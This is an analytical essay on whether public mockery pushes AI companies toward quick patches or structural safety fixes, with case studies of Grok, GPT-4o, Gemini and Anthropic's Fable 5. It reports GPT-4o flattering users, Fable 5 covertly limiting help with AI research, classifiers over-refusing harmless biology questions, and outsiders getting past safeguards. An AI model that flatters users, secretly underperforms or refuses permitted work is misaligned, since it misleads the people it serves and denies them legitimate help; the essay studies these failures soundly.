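# How public ridicule affects the safety fixes that AI companies adopt

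## Quick patches, structural fixes and public mockery

Public ridicule of AI companies is criticism that makes a product or decision look absurd through jokes, memes, screenshots or scornful coverage. It usually starts when an AI product publicly does something harmful or foolish, or when a safeguard, meaning any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm, interferes with something harmless. The company often changes course within days. It is harder to establish whether the ridicule had much to do with the change, and whether it pushes companies towards superficial repairs, deeper ones or the removal of safeguards.

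On January 9, 2026, xAI limited image generation by its chatbot Grok to paying subscribers, after users of Elon Musk's platform X had spent a week using Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* mocked the change in its headline. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said that xAI had turned the making of unlawful images into a "premium service" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*). Five days later, X announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. By then, according to Channels TV (2026), California's attorney general had opened an investigation and several countries had blocked Grok or begun inquiries, so ridicule was only one of the pressures on the company.

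### Who mocks, and what counts as mockery

Ordinary users supply the screenshots and often the words used to describe the problem. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, flatter everyone who used it, people called this "glazing". OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin used the same word when he announced the company's first fix, in a post that the software developer Simon Willison quoted.

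Hostile online communities are a looser group of people who dislike one company, enjoy breaking safeguards, or see safeguards as censorship. They don't all push companies in the same direction. Lawfare described Musk's supporters on X repeating his claim that calls to restrain Grok were an attempt to "suppress free speech". Rival developers and researchers have a professional stake, since a restriction on a leading model can affect their work. Journalists decide which jokes reach people who never use the product. Some of the politicians who join in the mockery can also regulate the companies.

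Ridicule only needs people to find its target absurd, which sets it apart from the other messages a company receives at the same time. A bug report gives engineers what they need to reproduce a fault, and it works without an audience. A legal threat carries a possible penalty. Reasoned criticism makes arguments that the company could answer. For example, Henry Ajder, a British deepfakes expert, told Nolan that people could get around the Grok paywall with false details and temporary payment methods, and that identifying offenders afterwards did not limit what the model could do.

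Anthropic drew both mockery and direct argument in June 2026, when it released its model Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on help with advanced AI development. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, imitated the restricted model: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried the same, which would increase the imbalance of power. Goldman (2026) quoted them side by side in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

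In practice, ridicule mixes with arguments and threats. Neyshabur used a joke to argue that limits on AI research also slow medicine, and the British government had already indicated that it might ban X when it mocked the paywall. Researchers who count jokes therefore learn little about why a company acted unless they also count the arguments and threats made alongside them.

### Where a company can intervene

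*Deployment Corrections* (2023) proposes a framework for responding to AI incidents. It groups restrictions on a released model by what they limit: who can use it, how often, with which capabilities, for which purposes, or whether anyone can use it at all. A company can also rewrite the model's instructions, retrain it, or change how it tests and releases products. The work takes anywhere from a few hours to several months.

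The system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user's first message, is usually the fastest thing to change. OpenAI finished releasing the flattering GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25, 2025, and edited the system prompt late on Sunday night, according to its postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A postmortem is a company's published account of what went wrong and what it will change. Editing the system prompt takes little work but doesn't change the trained model. A company can also rewrite the user's request. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to what people typed. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made the pictures more varied but left the bias in the model.

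Companies can also introduce usage caps and paywalls in hours or days. These reduce the number of people who can cause the harm, but they restrict innocent users too, and anyone who pays or waits can still get the model to do what it did before.

A rollback returns a product to an earlier version or withdraws a safeguard already in use. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous version of GPT-4o because it wanted to keep the service stable during the switch. A rollback removes whatever was good in the discarded version, which in this case included attempts to make better use of memory and fresher data. It does not fix whatever allowed the bad version to be released.

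Withdrawing the product altogether can be just as quick. *Deployment Corrections* notes that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay, which had turned abusive, in 16 hours, and that Meta pulled Galactica, a model prone to inventing facts, in three days. Few customers depended on either. The paper warns that companies will hesitate to withdraw a model once other businesses have built on it, since a shutdown breaks those businesses' applications and sends them to competitors. A company can also withdraw a single feature and never bring it back. After Google Photos labelled Black people as apes, Google spent years on unsuccessful repairs and then disabled the recognition of primates. Biderman and colleagues count this as a refusal to find the root cause, and the product still could not recognise gorillas more than a decade later.

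A classifier is a separate model that sorts requests or answers into allowed and blocked. Building or retraining one takes weeks. Some classifiers trigger a fallback, in which the system hands the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Classifiers also block some harmless requests, which are called false positives. Over-refusal is a similar problem, but it comes from the main model itself, which tends to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A classifier does not remove any of the main model's abilities, so a user who gets past it can still use them.

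Retraining changes the model itself and is slower than a quick patch. OpenAI had issued five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly a year. The company promised in its first statement on the flattery, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to refine its core training techniques as well as roll back the update. Retraining takes computing power and staff time, and each round can break something that worked. It also doesn't guarantee a deep repair. Biderman and colleagues point to studies in which safety training failed after further training on harmless data, or when somebody put a forbidden question in the past tense.

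A company can announce changes to its testing and release rules in a week, but they take effect only with the next release and don't fix the product already in use. They also slow releases, because a rule strict enough to matter will sometimes hold back an update that users like. Outsiders can rarely check whether the company follows its rules.

### Telling a patch from a structural fix

A quick patch is a change made in hours or days that alters what users see without altering what produced the fault. A structural fix is a change to training, testing, release rules, product design or governance that addresses the cause. Quality managers in other industries have long made a similar distinction. *Cause Analysis and Corrective Action*, from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), explains that the international standard ISO 9000 uses "correction" for removing a detected fault and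 "corrective action" for removing its cause. ANSI treats both as necessary, because a correction can stop the damage while somebody looks for the cause. A quick patch is therefore a problem only when a company does nothing further.

*Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a quick patch that may have left the underlying fault in place. In 2023, a self-driving system was involved in a fatal crash with a parked firetruck that had its lights on. Chang, Shen and colleagues found no reports of further firetruck crashes and infer that the developer had patched that scenario. In 2025, the same system was involved in a potentially fatal crash with a parked school bus that had its lights on. They attribute both crashes to a failure to stop for public service vehicles standing in traffic near pedestrians. Because their only evidence for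 the patch is the absence of reports, the example shows how a narrow fix could fail but is weak evidence that one did.

They also calculate how many rounds each kind of repair takes. Suppose a product has *M* undiscovered faults in *K* equal groups, each with a shared cause, and one scenario is drawn at random each round. A company that repairs only the fault that comes up, with probability *p*<sub>R</sub> of success, needs on average (*M*/*p*<sub>R</sub>)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*M*) rounds to clear them all. A company that tries to repair the whole group, with a lower probability of success *p*<sub>P</sub>, needs on average (*K*/*p*<sub>P</sub>)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*). For 1,000 faults in 50 groups, with a 90% chance of success for single repairs and 30% for group repairs, the formulas give about 8,300 rounds for single repairs and 750 for group repairs.

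The advantage disappears if the faults have little in common. The model also assumes that every fault is equally likely to surface and that no repair undoes an earlier one. Mockery makes the first of these assumptions less realistic, because people share the faults that are funny, and those may not be the ones that matter most. Chang and colleagues think patching persists because it yields visible progress in the short run and suits the way software teams already handle incidents. Ridicule plausibly makes patching more attractive, because anyone can test whether a mocked output still occurs, while almost nobody can check a training method.

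Some fixes are hard to classify. OpenAI's rollback removed the flattering version of GPT-4o from the product entirely, but it was still a quick patch because it did not address the decisions that had brought the update to the public. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it came to believe that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal holding sycophancy, the technical term for such flattery, in check. It had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because a small trial group of users liked it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company release a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. The structural fix was OpenAI's later promise to test for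 sycophancy before release and to let bad behaviour block a launch even when the usage figures look good.

The opposite difficulty arises with Fable 5's biology classifier. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Over several weeks it rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in the company's own tests, and describes no change to Fable 5 itself. The retraining fixed the cause of the problem, because the fault was the blocking of harmless questions and the classifier was responsible for it. Someone who counts only changes to the main model would still call this a patch. If the fault had been Fable 5's capacity to help with a biological weapon, the same work would have left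 the cause in place.

Whether a fix is structural or a patch depends more on where the fault lies than on how long the repair took or how technical it was. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) treats system prompts and training data as separate sources of incidents for a similar reason. In an early account, McLaughlin blamed the system message for the flattery. If that was right, the Sunday-night edit removed the cause within hours. OpenAI's postmortem attributed the flattery to training, which would make the same edit a patch.

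### Too weak or too strict

The Grok paywall drew scorn for doing too little, while Fable 5's hidden limits drew scorn for restricting too much and doing so in secret. The press calls both reactions "backlash", but they push companies in opposite directions. A company that gives in to the first complaint adds or strengthens safeguards, while one that gives in to the second discloses, narrows or removes them. The second company can also choose between a quick response, such as switching the safeguard off, and a slower one, such as training it to draw finer distinctions.

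Responding to complaints about weak safeguards can provoke complaints about overly strict ones, and vice versa. After outside researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and the US government intervened, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier in under three weeks. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

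People who laugh at the same safeguard may also want different changes, so whether an outcry succeeded depends on which change is meant. According to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Anthropic agreed a day after release to make the hidden limits visible, but it kept the restriction itself. Willison welcomed the visibility but thought it would have been much better to drop that category of refusals entirely.

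### Six questions for every case

Episodes this varied become comparable only when the same questions go to each of them.

1. What failed? The candidates include the model's training, its instructions, a classifier and the process that approved the release. The answer decides whether a later change counts as a patch or a structural fix.

2. What was the first fix? An announcement can run ahead of the facts. On the day of the Grok paywall, Quartz reported that the separate Grok app still made images without a subscription, and Tech Brew (2026) that people had found simple workarounds on X within hours.

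3. Who mocked it, and how? A user's meme, a headline and a minister's remark reach different people and carry different consequences.

4. What changed next? Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, sorted press reports of responses to AI incidents, and they keep immediate restrictions and rollbacks apart from lasting changes of process, and both apart from denial. They warn that companies do most retraining, engineering work and internal rule-making out of public view. The public record therefore probably understates structural fixes.

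5. How long did it take? The starting and stopping points need stating. For GPT-4o, counting from the end of the rollout, OpenAI took two days to edit the system prompt, about four to complete the rollback and seven to announce new release rules.

6. What else could explain the change? Expert criticism, lost customers and regulators are the usual rivals to ridicule, and so are the company's existing plans. On the day Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn told Goldman that the safeguards would block some harmless requests at first and that the company was already working on improvements. The looser biology classifier that followed in August may have owed something to the complaints, but Anthropic had said it was coming.

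## Why mockery might change what a company does

Mockery might change what a company does by harming its reputation, making customers less willing to stay, or giving managers information they lacked. It has to work through routes like these because a joke about a chatbot carries no fine and breaks no contract. Crisis communication, political economy and safety engineering each offer a theory of one of these routes. Scholars developed all three theories for other industries, and they differ on whether public pressure leads to good repairs.

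### What a company stands to lose

The communication scholar Timothy Coombs developed situational crisis communication theory to help organisations protect their reputations when something goes wrong. It holds that people look for the cause of a bad event, and the more responsible they hold the organisation, the less they think of it. They blame a company very little for a false rumour or tampering by an outsider, slightly more for a technical accident, and heavily for human error or deliberate misconduct. As blame grows, sympathy gives way to anger and schadenfreude, and ridicule is one way of expressing both. In slides from the Institute for Public Relations (2013), Coombs also describes a "Velcro effect", in which people blame an organisation more for a new crisis if it has a history of crises or of treating people badly, while a good record offers little protection.

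The company can deny, diminish or rebuild. Popchanovska and colleagues use the theory in their taxonomy of responses to AI incidents. They count attacks on the accuser and scapegoating as denial, excuses and justifications as diminishing, and apology and compensation as rebuilding. Responses that accept more responsibility cost more, so Coombs advises companies to match the response to the blame. A full apology for an accident earns no more goodwill than an excuse combined with an explanation and concern for the victims, and it may make the problem seem worse than people had thought.

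Anthropic chose to hide Fable 5's limits, which on this theory should attract heavy blame. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" (Fortune, 2026). Developers had already complained that year about unannounced changes to its programming tool, Claude Code, and that history should add to the blame.

The experiments behind the theory mostly measure how people react to a company's words, which is weak evidence about what managers decide. Coombs does put safety ahead of reputation, advising companies to first tell people how to protect themselves, then express sympathy and explain what they are correcting. But if the public can't tell a quick patch from a structural fix, announcing either will reassure people equally well. The theory gives a reason to expect companies to respond more generously when they are blamed more, but little reason to think they will fix the problem more thoroughly.

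A second theory is about bargaining power. In *Going Head to Head*, Baron (2003) uses "private politics" for attempts to make a company change its practices without relying on lawmaking or law enforcement. Activists threaten to damage the company, and its managers weigh the damage against the cost of giving in. Ridicule can be part of the threat. Around the 2000 Sydney Olympics, Greenpeace campaigned against the climate-warming refrigerants in Coke machines. It made a poster that showed Coca-Cola's polar bears on a melting ice cap above the words "Enjoy Climate Change", and asked people to stick it on the machines. Coca-Cola promised to eliminate the refrigerants by the 2004 Athens Olympics. This was a commitment to replace equipment over several years, so mockery can at least accompany a structural fix when it is part of an organised campaign.

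Baron expects campaigns to work best when the message is simple and morally clear, and when customers can easily switch to a rival. Chatbot subscribers can switch easily. A business that has built its software around one model can't, and Baron considers companies that sell to other businesses generally less vulnerable. Abito, Besanko and Diermeier (2014), in *Private Politics and Public Interest*, model campaigns that aim to harm a firm's reputation. In their standard case of a campaign that benefits society, the firm cares intensely about its reputation, the activist is not excessively "passionate", and the harm at issue is serious.

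Pressure can also win a concession that experts think is mistaken. In 1995, Greenpeace activists occupied the Brent Spar, an oil storage facility that Shell planned to sink in the North Sea. Shell's sales in Germany fell by 20 to 30 percent, and the company abandoned the plan. An article in *Nature* soon afterwards concluded that sinking the facility would probably have had minimal environmental impact. Greenpeace had estimated that it held 5,000 tons of oil sludge, against Shell's estimate of 100, and later apologised for the error. During the dispute, the chairman of Shell Germany had cited studies in favour of sinking the facility. A Greenpeace campaigner replied that "Joe Six-Pack won't understand your technical details". AI companies face the same problem when a single screenshot is enough to mock a safeguard that takes several pages to justify.

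Companies can resist public pressure if the public will accept their evidence. In 1982, Jesse Jackson threatened the brewer Anheuser-Busch with a boycott over its business with Black Americans. The company sent a vice president to present its record on minority employees and suppliers in the cities where Jackson was speaking. Jackson never got the agreement he had asked for.

Baron's theory fits online mockery less well in one respect, because nobody can call off a meme the way Greenpeace could call off a campaign in return for a promise. An AI company therefore can't bargain with its mockers for time to make a slow repair. It can ignore them or do something that makes the joke stop working.

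Famous cases also exaggerate how often pressure succeeds. Baron points out that people mostly remember the boycotts that worked, although most boycotts probably fail. He adds that studies of share prices disagree about how much damage boycotts do. Yet counting campaigns would understate their influence, because some companies change their policies in advance to avoid becoming targets. He compares this to the way the US Congress modifies bills to avoid a presidential veto. If AI companies do the same, mocking one of them may have its largest effect on decisions that its rivals never announce.

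### What a company can learn

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control in her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she explains that whoever or whatever controls a system needs a goal, a way to act on the system, a model of how it works, and a way to find out what state it is in. Accidents follow when those in control lack the right constraints or fail to enforce them. Missing, wrong or late feedback is a common reason, and Leveson's rule is that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel".

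Public complaints are one way an AI company gets feedback on its systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies a method built on STAMP, suggests that companies may need outside scrutiny where the analysis shows that they lack feedback. Outsiders matter most when people inside the company don't readily pass on bad news. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) lists cultures of "no bad news" and relentless rush among the preconditions of disaster, and finds them widespread in the technology industry. Jokes about GPT-4o's flattery gave OpenAI much the same information as its own testers' earlier doubts, but were harder to ignore.

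The two theories differ on denial. In Coombs's scheme, denial is a sensible answer to a false rumour. Popchanovska and colleagues argue that when the complaint is true, denial protects the company's reputation but blocks or delays feedback and postpones the repair.

Ridicule also gives a company poor feedback on whether a fix has worked. Leveson describes accidents in which operators commanded a valve to move and received a signal that it had moved, although the signal showed only that power had reached the valve. A company can be misled in a similar way when people stop mocking its product. They may have stopped because the embarrassing answer has disappeared or because they have lost interest, and neither shows that the cause is gone.

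People who mock a failure also look for somebody to blame, and Leveson argues that investigators who want a culprit tend to stop when they find one. In 1995, an American Airlines pilot approaching Cali in Colombia typed "R" into the flight computer to select a beacon called Rozo. The computer used that letter for a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards mountains and crashed. Jokes usually offer only one explanation, but Leveson gives seven for the pilot's mistake, from the crew's hurry to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases, and argues that preventing another such accident requires attention to all of them.

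Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, distinguishes between the events that lead directly to an accident, the conditions that produced those events, and systemic causes such as production pressure and poor reporting. Removing the systemic causes prevents the widest range of accidents. Kroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example from the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The physicist Richard Feynman showed on television afterwards that a rubber seal failed in the cold. He was right, but some people at NASA and its contractors had known of the risk, and the harder question was why the organisation had not acted on it. A viral screenshot can likewise show a real fault without leading anyone to examine the release process.

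A company may also overcorrect a fault if it doesn't allow for the delay between a fix and its effect, as control theory requires. Ridicule arrives within hours, but retraining takes weeks. If managers keep making changes until the jokes stop, they may add several patches before the retraining takes effect, and the combined changes may go too far.

### Why ridicule might favour quick patches

These theories supply most of the premises for a pessimistic argument. Ridicule pressures a company to make a change that people can see, and outsiders can't see structural work. Public attention also soon moves elsewhere. A company that wants the ridicule to end will therefore make a visible change first, and by the time the structural work is due, the pressure to do it will have gone.

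Baron's account of McDonald's offers a good precedent for the demand for visible change. By 1990, a campaign group had pressed the company into replacing its polystyrene sandwich box, which millions of customers handled, with paper. McDonald's then set up a joint task force with another group, Environmental Defense, which found that 79 percent of the waste on the company's premises arose behind the counter. Public pressure had changed the packaging that customers saw, but identifying the waste behind the counter took a private investigation.

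It is hard to prove that attention fades. *Public Platforms*, by Ananny and Gillespie, describes a "cycle of shocks and exceptions" on social media platforms, which suggests bursts of pressure and one-off responses. Shell faced about seven weeks of pressure over the Brent Spar, but Greenpeace had the money, staff and television footage to keep the story in the news. Spontaneous mockery has no such organiser. However, people can share old screenshots again whenever the company makes a similar mistake.

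*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) states the remaining premise in its title, and is about how hard it is to sustain improvements to the way organisations work. This lack of credit exists inside companies as well as outside them. According to Kroll and colleagues, organisations often see safety work as adding cost and delaying projects, and their incentives shift effort towards improving what the product can do. An engineer who improves the release tests may have only an absence of incidents to show for it, whereas one who removes an embarrassing answer overnight has a visible result.

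Even if all of this is true, the conclusion also depends on the quick patch displacing the structural fix, and a patch can instead give the company time to develop that fix. The argument is strongest when ridicule is the only pressure on the company, and weakest when a regulator, a court or a determined group of employees keeps pressing it to address the problem after the public has moved on.

### The cost of patching twice

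The main reply is that ridicule makes a second superficial fix more damaging to the company. Coombs's "Velcro effect" implies that people will blame a company more for a fault it has already promised to fix. A manager who expects this has a selfish reason to fix the fault properly.

Mockery can make a structural fix cheaper than a patch by raising the cost of a repeat failure. Suppose a patch costs *c*, and a structural fix costs *C* and always works. After a patch, the fault returns publicly with probability *q* and then costs the company *L*. The patch is cheaper on average only if *c* + *qL* is less than *C*. As an invented example, suppose a patch costs 1, a structural fix costs 10, and the chance of a public recurrence is 30%. If a recurrence would cost 20, the patch has an expected cost of 7 and the company should choose it. If mockery of the first failure has raised the cost of a recurrence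 to 40, the patch has an expected cost of 13 and the structural fix is the better choice. Mockery may also raise *q*, because people enjoy checking whether a fault they laughed at is still there.

However, the public has to recognise that the fault has recurred. Many people would see the self-driving system's crashes into a firetruck and a school bus as unrelated, even if the same fault caused both. Managers who expect to change jobs before the fault returns may also care little about *L*.

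Companies can also escape ridicule by removing whatever people are mocking. Google did this when it stopped its photo software from recognizing primates. Removal is especially tempting when people are mocking a safeguard, because switching it off ends the complaints at once, and if harm follows, nobody may ever connect it with the decision.

### What the public sees of a safeguard

The public evidence about a safety classifier can consist mostly of its mistakes, even when the classifier is accurate. Suppose an AI company receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones. It catches 950 harmful requests, misses 50, and wrongly blocks about 50,000 harmless ones. Roughly 98% of all blocks are mistakes because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones.

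Any of the 50,000 wrong blocks can be screenshotted and posted, and if one affected user in 1,000 complains publicly, 50 new examples appear every day. The people behind the 950 correct blocks have little reason to publicise what they asked for, and nobody can tell which of them would have gone on to cause harm. The public rarely learns of the 50 misses either, unless something terrible happens and an investigator traces it back to the model.

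Now suppose that the company cuts wrong blocks by 85%. The table shows this cut with two different catch rates.

| Invented case | Wrong blocks a day | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Wrong blocks per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 50,000 | 950 | 50 | 53 |
| 85% fewer wrong blocks, still catches 95% | 7,500 | 950 | 50 | 8 |
| 85% fewer wrong blocks, now catches 80% | 7,500 | 800 | 200 | 9 |

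Users would have the same experience in the last two cases, and the ratio of wrong blocks to catches would be almost the same. But in the last case the company would miss four times as many harmful requests as before. In both cases, at the same rate of posting, seven or eight new screenshots would still appear every day, enough to keep the mockery going.

The 85% in this invented example matches the reduction in biology fallbacks that Anthropic reported for Fable 5, but Anthropic's figure counts all biology fallbacks, including correct ones. Correct catches make up less than 2% of all blocks in the example, so total blocks could fall by 85% whether the classifier kept every correct catch or lost them all. Anthropic says it verified that the retrained classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content (dual-use research can be used for good or harm). It gives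 no figure for harmful requests missed before or after the change.

The missing figure matters because Anthropic deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, as it explains in its account of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Narrowing that margin without improving the classifier would let more harmful requests through. A classifier that draws finer distinctions can block fewer harmless requests without letting more harmful ones through, and Anthropic says its new biology classifier does this. To check that claim, outsiders would need to know both how often the classifier blocks harmless requests and how often it misses harmful ones.

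Miss rates are hard to measure because a company can't count the harmful requests it failed to notice. It has to estimate the number from test questions or by reviewing a sample of the requests it allowed. It may also worry that publishing the rate would help attackers, although a single overall rate would tell them much less than a list of the requests that got through. Without such a figure, a ridiculed company lacks the kind of record that Anheuser-Busch could present in its own defence.

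The imbalance reverses when the harm is public. Grok's sexualised images appeared on X, where victims and journalists could see them, so they could screenshot each failure of the safeguard. Ridicule should therefore push companies towards stricter safeguards against visible harms and looser safeguards against hidden ones, regardless of which harms are worse.

### What the theories predict

If ridicule mainly leads companies to make patches, the first change after widespread mockery should usually be one that anyone can check in the product. Changes to training, testing or release rules should follow mainly when companies also face longer-lasting pressure. Repeated cases of companies changing their training, testing or release rules under ridicule alone would count against the argument.

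If the reply about second patches is right, a company will make a deeper repair when people mock it again for a recognisably similar fault. Repeated superficial fixes to the same fault would contradict the reply, particularly if the mockery grew each time.

Baron's theory predicts that companies will concede faster on products that individuals can easily abandon than on those sold mainly to businesses or governments. If companies respond just as quickly where customers can't leave, the threat of losing customers probably doesn't drive their response.

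If ridicule leads companies to focus on their most visible errors, those that loosen a mocked safeguard would probably report how many fewer harmless requests it blocks more often than how many harmful requests it now misses. If companies regularly published both figures, that would suggest they can respond to ridicule without letting the most visible errors decide how strict a safeguard should be.

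## Viral failures and the fixes that followed

Between February 2024 and January 2026, Google, OpenAI and xAI each changed a product within days of a public outcry, but they faced different pressures. Google's loudest critics were its political opponents, and OpenAI's were its own users. xAI also faced regulators who could fine X or block it.

### Gemini's historical pictures, February 2024

Google's Gemini chatbot began generating pictures of people at the start of February 2024. Three weeks later, X users were sharing images in which it had drawn America's Founding Fathers as Black, Asian and Native American men, and a pope as an Indian woman. Others had received what Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* called "racially diverse Nazis", or found that Gemini would not draw white people at all.

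Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave Google's account of two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players may not want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning made no exception for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as historical scenes. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests that it treated as sensitive.

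The tuning was a fix for an earlier bias. Image generators learn from pictures on the web, and when a request doesn't specify race or sex, they tend to draw the most common type of person. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023) gives the example of a generator that draws only one kind of person for "CEO". It suggests generating more pictures when a set's entropy, a measure of how evenly the set covers different groups, falls below a minimum. If a share *p*<sub>i</sub> of the pictures shows group *i*, the entropy is −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log₂ *p*<sub>i</sub>. With four groups, it is 0 when every picture shows the same group and 2 when each group has a quarter of the pictures.

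A rule like this is meant for requests that don't specify a group. But neither "a pope" nor "a CEO" mentions sex or race, so a system that checks only for demographic words will treat the two alike. Google's system made this kind of mistake, whatever method it used.

Google did not describe the method. In The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024), Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, suggested that the company might have added ethnic terms to requests without users seeing them, or ranked the finished pictures so that darker-skinned people came first. Both methods leave the trained model unchanged, and Mitchell would have preferred better training data. According to the Post, companies typically adopt such rules after bad publicity because the rules cost less than filtering billions of training pictures. OpenAI had done much the same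 with DALL-E in 2022. Embarrassment over too many white faces had thus encouraged the cheap fix that led to Gemini's failure.

The jokes spread mainly through accounts hostile to Google's politics. The X account @EndofWokeness posted pictures of the Founding Fathers, the Vikings and the pope together, and Musk and the psychologist Jordan Peterson amplified the posts. The New York Post put one of the pictures on its front page, which House Republicans reposted with the caption "Joe Biden's America". The Daily Beast's *Google pulls Gemini's AI image generator after woke photos* quotes a former Google engineer who found it "embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist". Musk, whose company makes a competing chatbot, wrote of Google's "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming", according to The News International's *Elon Musk slams Google's Gemini as 'racist,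 sexist' amid AI bot wars*.

These critics objected both that the pictures were false and that Google had tried to show a range of people at all. Google could address the first complaint by making the system sensitive to context, but it could satisfy people who held the second only by giving up its aim. It was also hard to tell from the screenshots how often Gemini went wrong. Before the pause, a reporter from The Washington Post made six requests that didn't specify race, including ones for a teacher and an engineer, and Gemini drew white people.

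On Wednesday, February 21, Google admitted that the feature was "missing the mark" but defended the idea of showing many kinds of people. By Thursday morning it had switched off all pictures of people. This quick fix removed accurate pictures along with the false ones.

The following Tuesday, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised structural changes, better launch processes and more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures. He made these promises in a memo published in Albergotti's (2024) *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*. Weak testing seems to have been part of the problem. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the feature had gone through several internal reviews but Google had not tested all the ways it might misbehave.

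In April, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that Google was moving some of its responsible-AI teams into Google DeepMind, the division that builds the models. Other teams had joined the central Trust and Safety group, and Google was standardising what an AI feature must pass before launch. These changes address how a bad feature reaches the public, but it is less clear whether the mockery prompted them. Pichai described the wider reorganisation as a continuation of a year's work to simplify the company and speed it up, and the memo does not mention the historical pictures.

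Google kept Gemini's pictures of people turned off for six months. On August 28, 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced their return with a new model, Imagen 3, for paying customers first and only in English. Google reported better test sets and red-teaming, and said it would not support photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any depictions of minors. Google could have restored the feature much sooner if it had only wanted to end the jokes, so the long absence is fairly good evidence that it did real work on the problem.

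Later tests suggest that the work fixed the fault that drew ridicule but not the older one. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) tested image generators on 60 short descriptions, with 100 pictures for each. Twenty of the descriptions, such as "farmer", fitted anyone, while the others, such as "pope" and "samurai", implied a sex or a race. The researchers measured precision, the share of the groups shown that fitted the description, and recall, the share of the fitting groups that were shown. Imagen 3 had high precision, so it rarely produced mismatches such as a female pope. Its recall was low, so it often showed a narrow range of people where a wider one would have been accurate.

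In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested a newer Google model, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, with neutral requests such as "a person, photorealistic". Face-analysis software classified 95.9% of its 1,600 pictures as white and none as Black or Asian. It also classified 93.7% as women, which Balestri thinks may reflect an overcorrection of an earlier male bias. The software may miss some variety, because the model's skin tones were darker and more varied than those of OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The software classified 96.9% of the OpenAI model's pictures as white. OpenAI never went through the Gemini affair, so the bias can persist without such an episode, and the figures don't show that mockery brought it back at Google.

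Google did not have to choose between the two errors. Friedrich and colleagues asked a language model several times which sexes and races fitted a description, then used the majority answer to rewrite the image request. On another image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, this improved both precision and recall. Platformer had blamed prompt rewriting for Gemini's failures, but rewriting seems to work if the system checks the context first. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem could be solved with a lot of work, but that Google's staff probably lacked the resources to do it properly in the time they had.

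Ridicule is only one plausible explanation for the speed of the pause. A company whose business is information has its own reason to withdraw false pictures, and Platformer already expected the subject to come up at a congressional hearing. Political pressure also continued after the jokes had faded. In July 2025, 17 months after the pause, a US executive order in the Federal Register (2025) cited the inaccurate images of the pope, Founding Fathers and Vikings to help justify rules on the AI that the government buys. A company that keeps its image generator's defaults narrow today may therefore be more concerned about a government customer than about further ridicule.

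### ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025

In April 2025, most of OpenAI's critics were its own users, who mocked GPT-4o's flattery by proposing silly ideas and posting the replies. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that when one user asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". A Reddit user described a business that sold excrement on sticks, and ChatGPT called it genius. Willison, who picked this example as a favourite, heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem.

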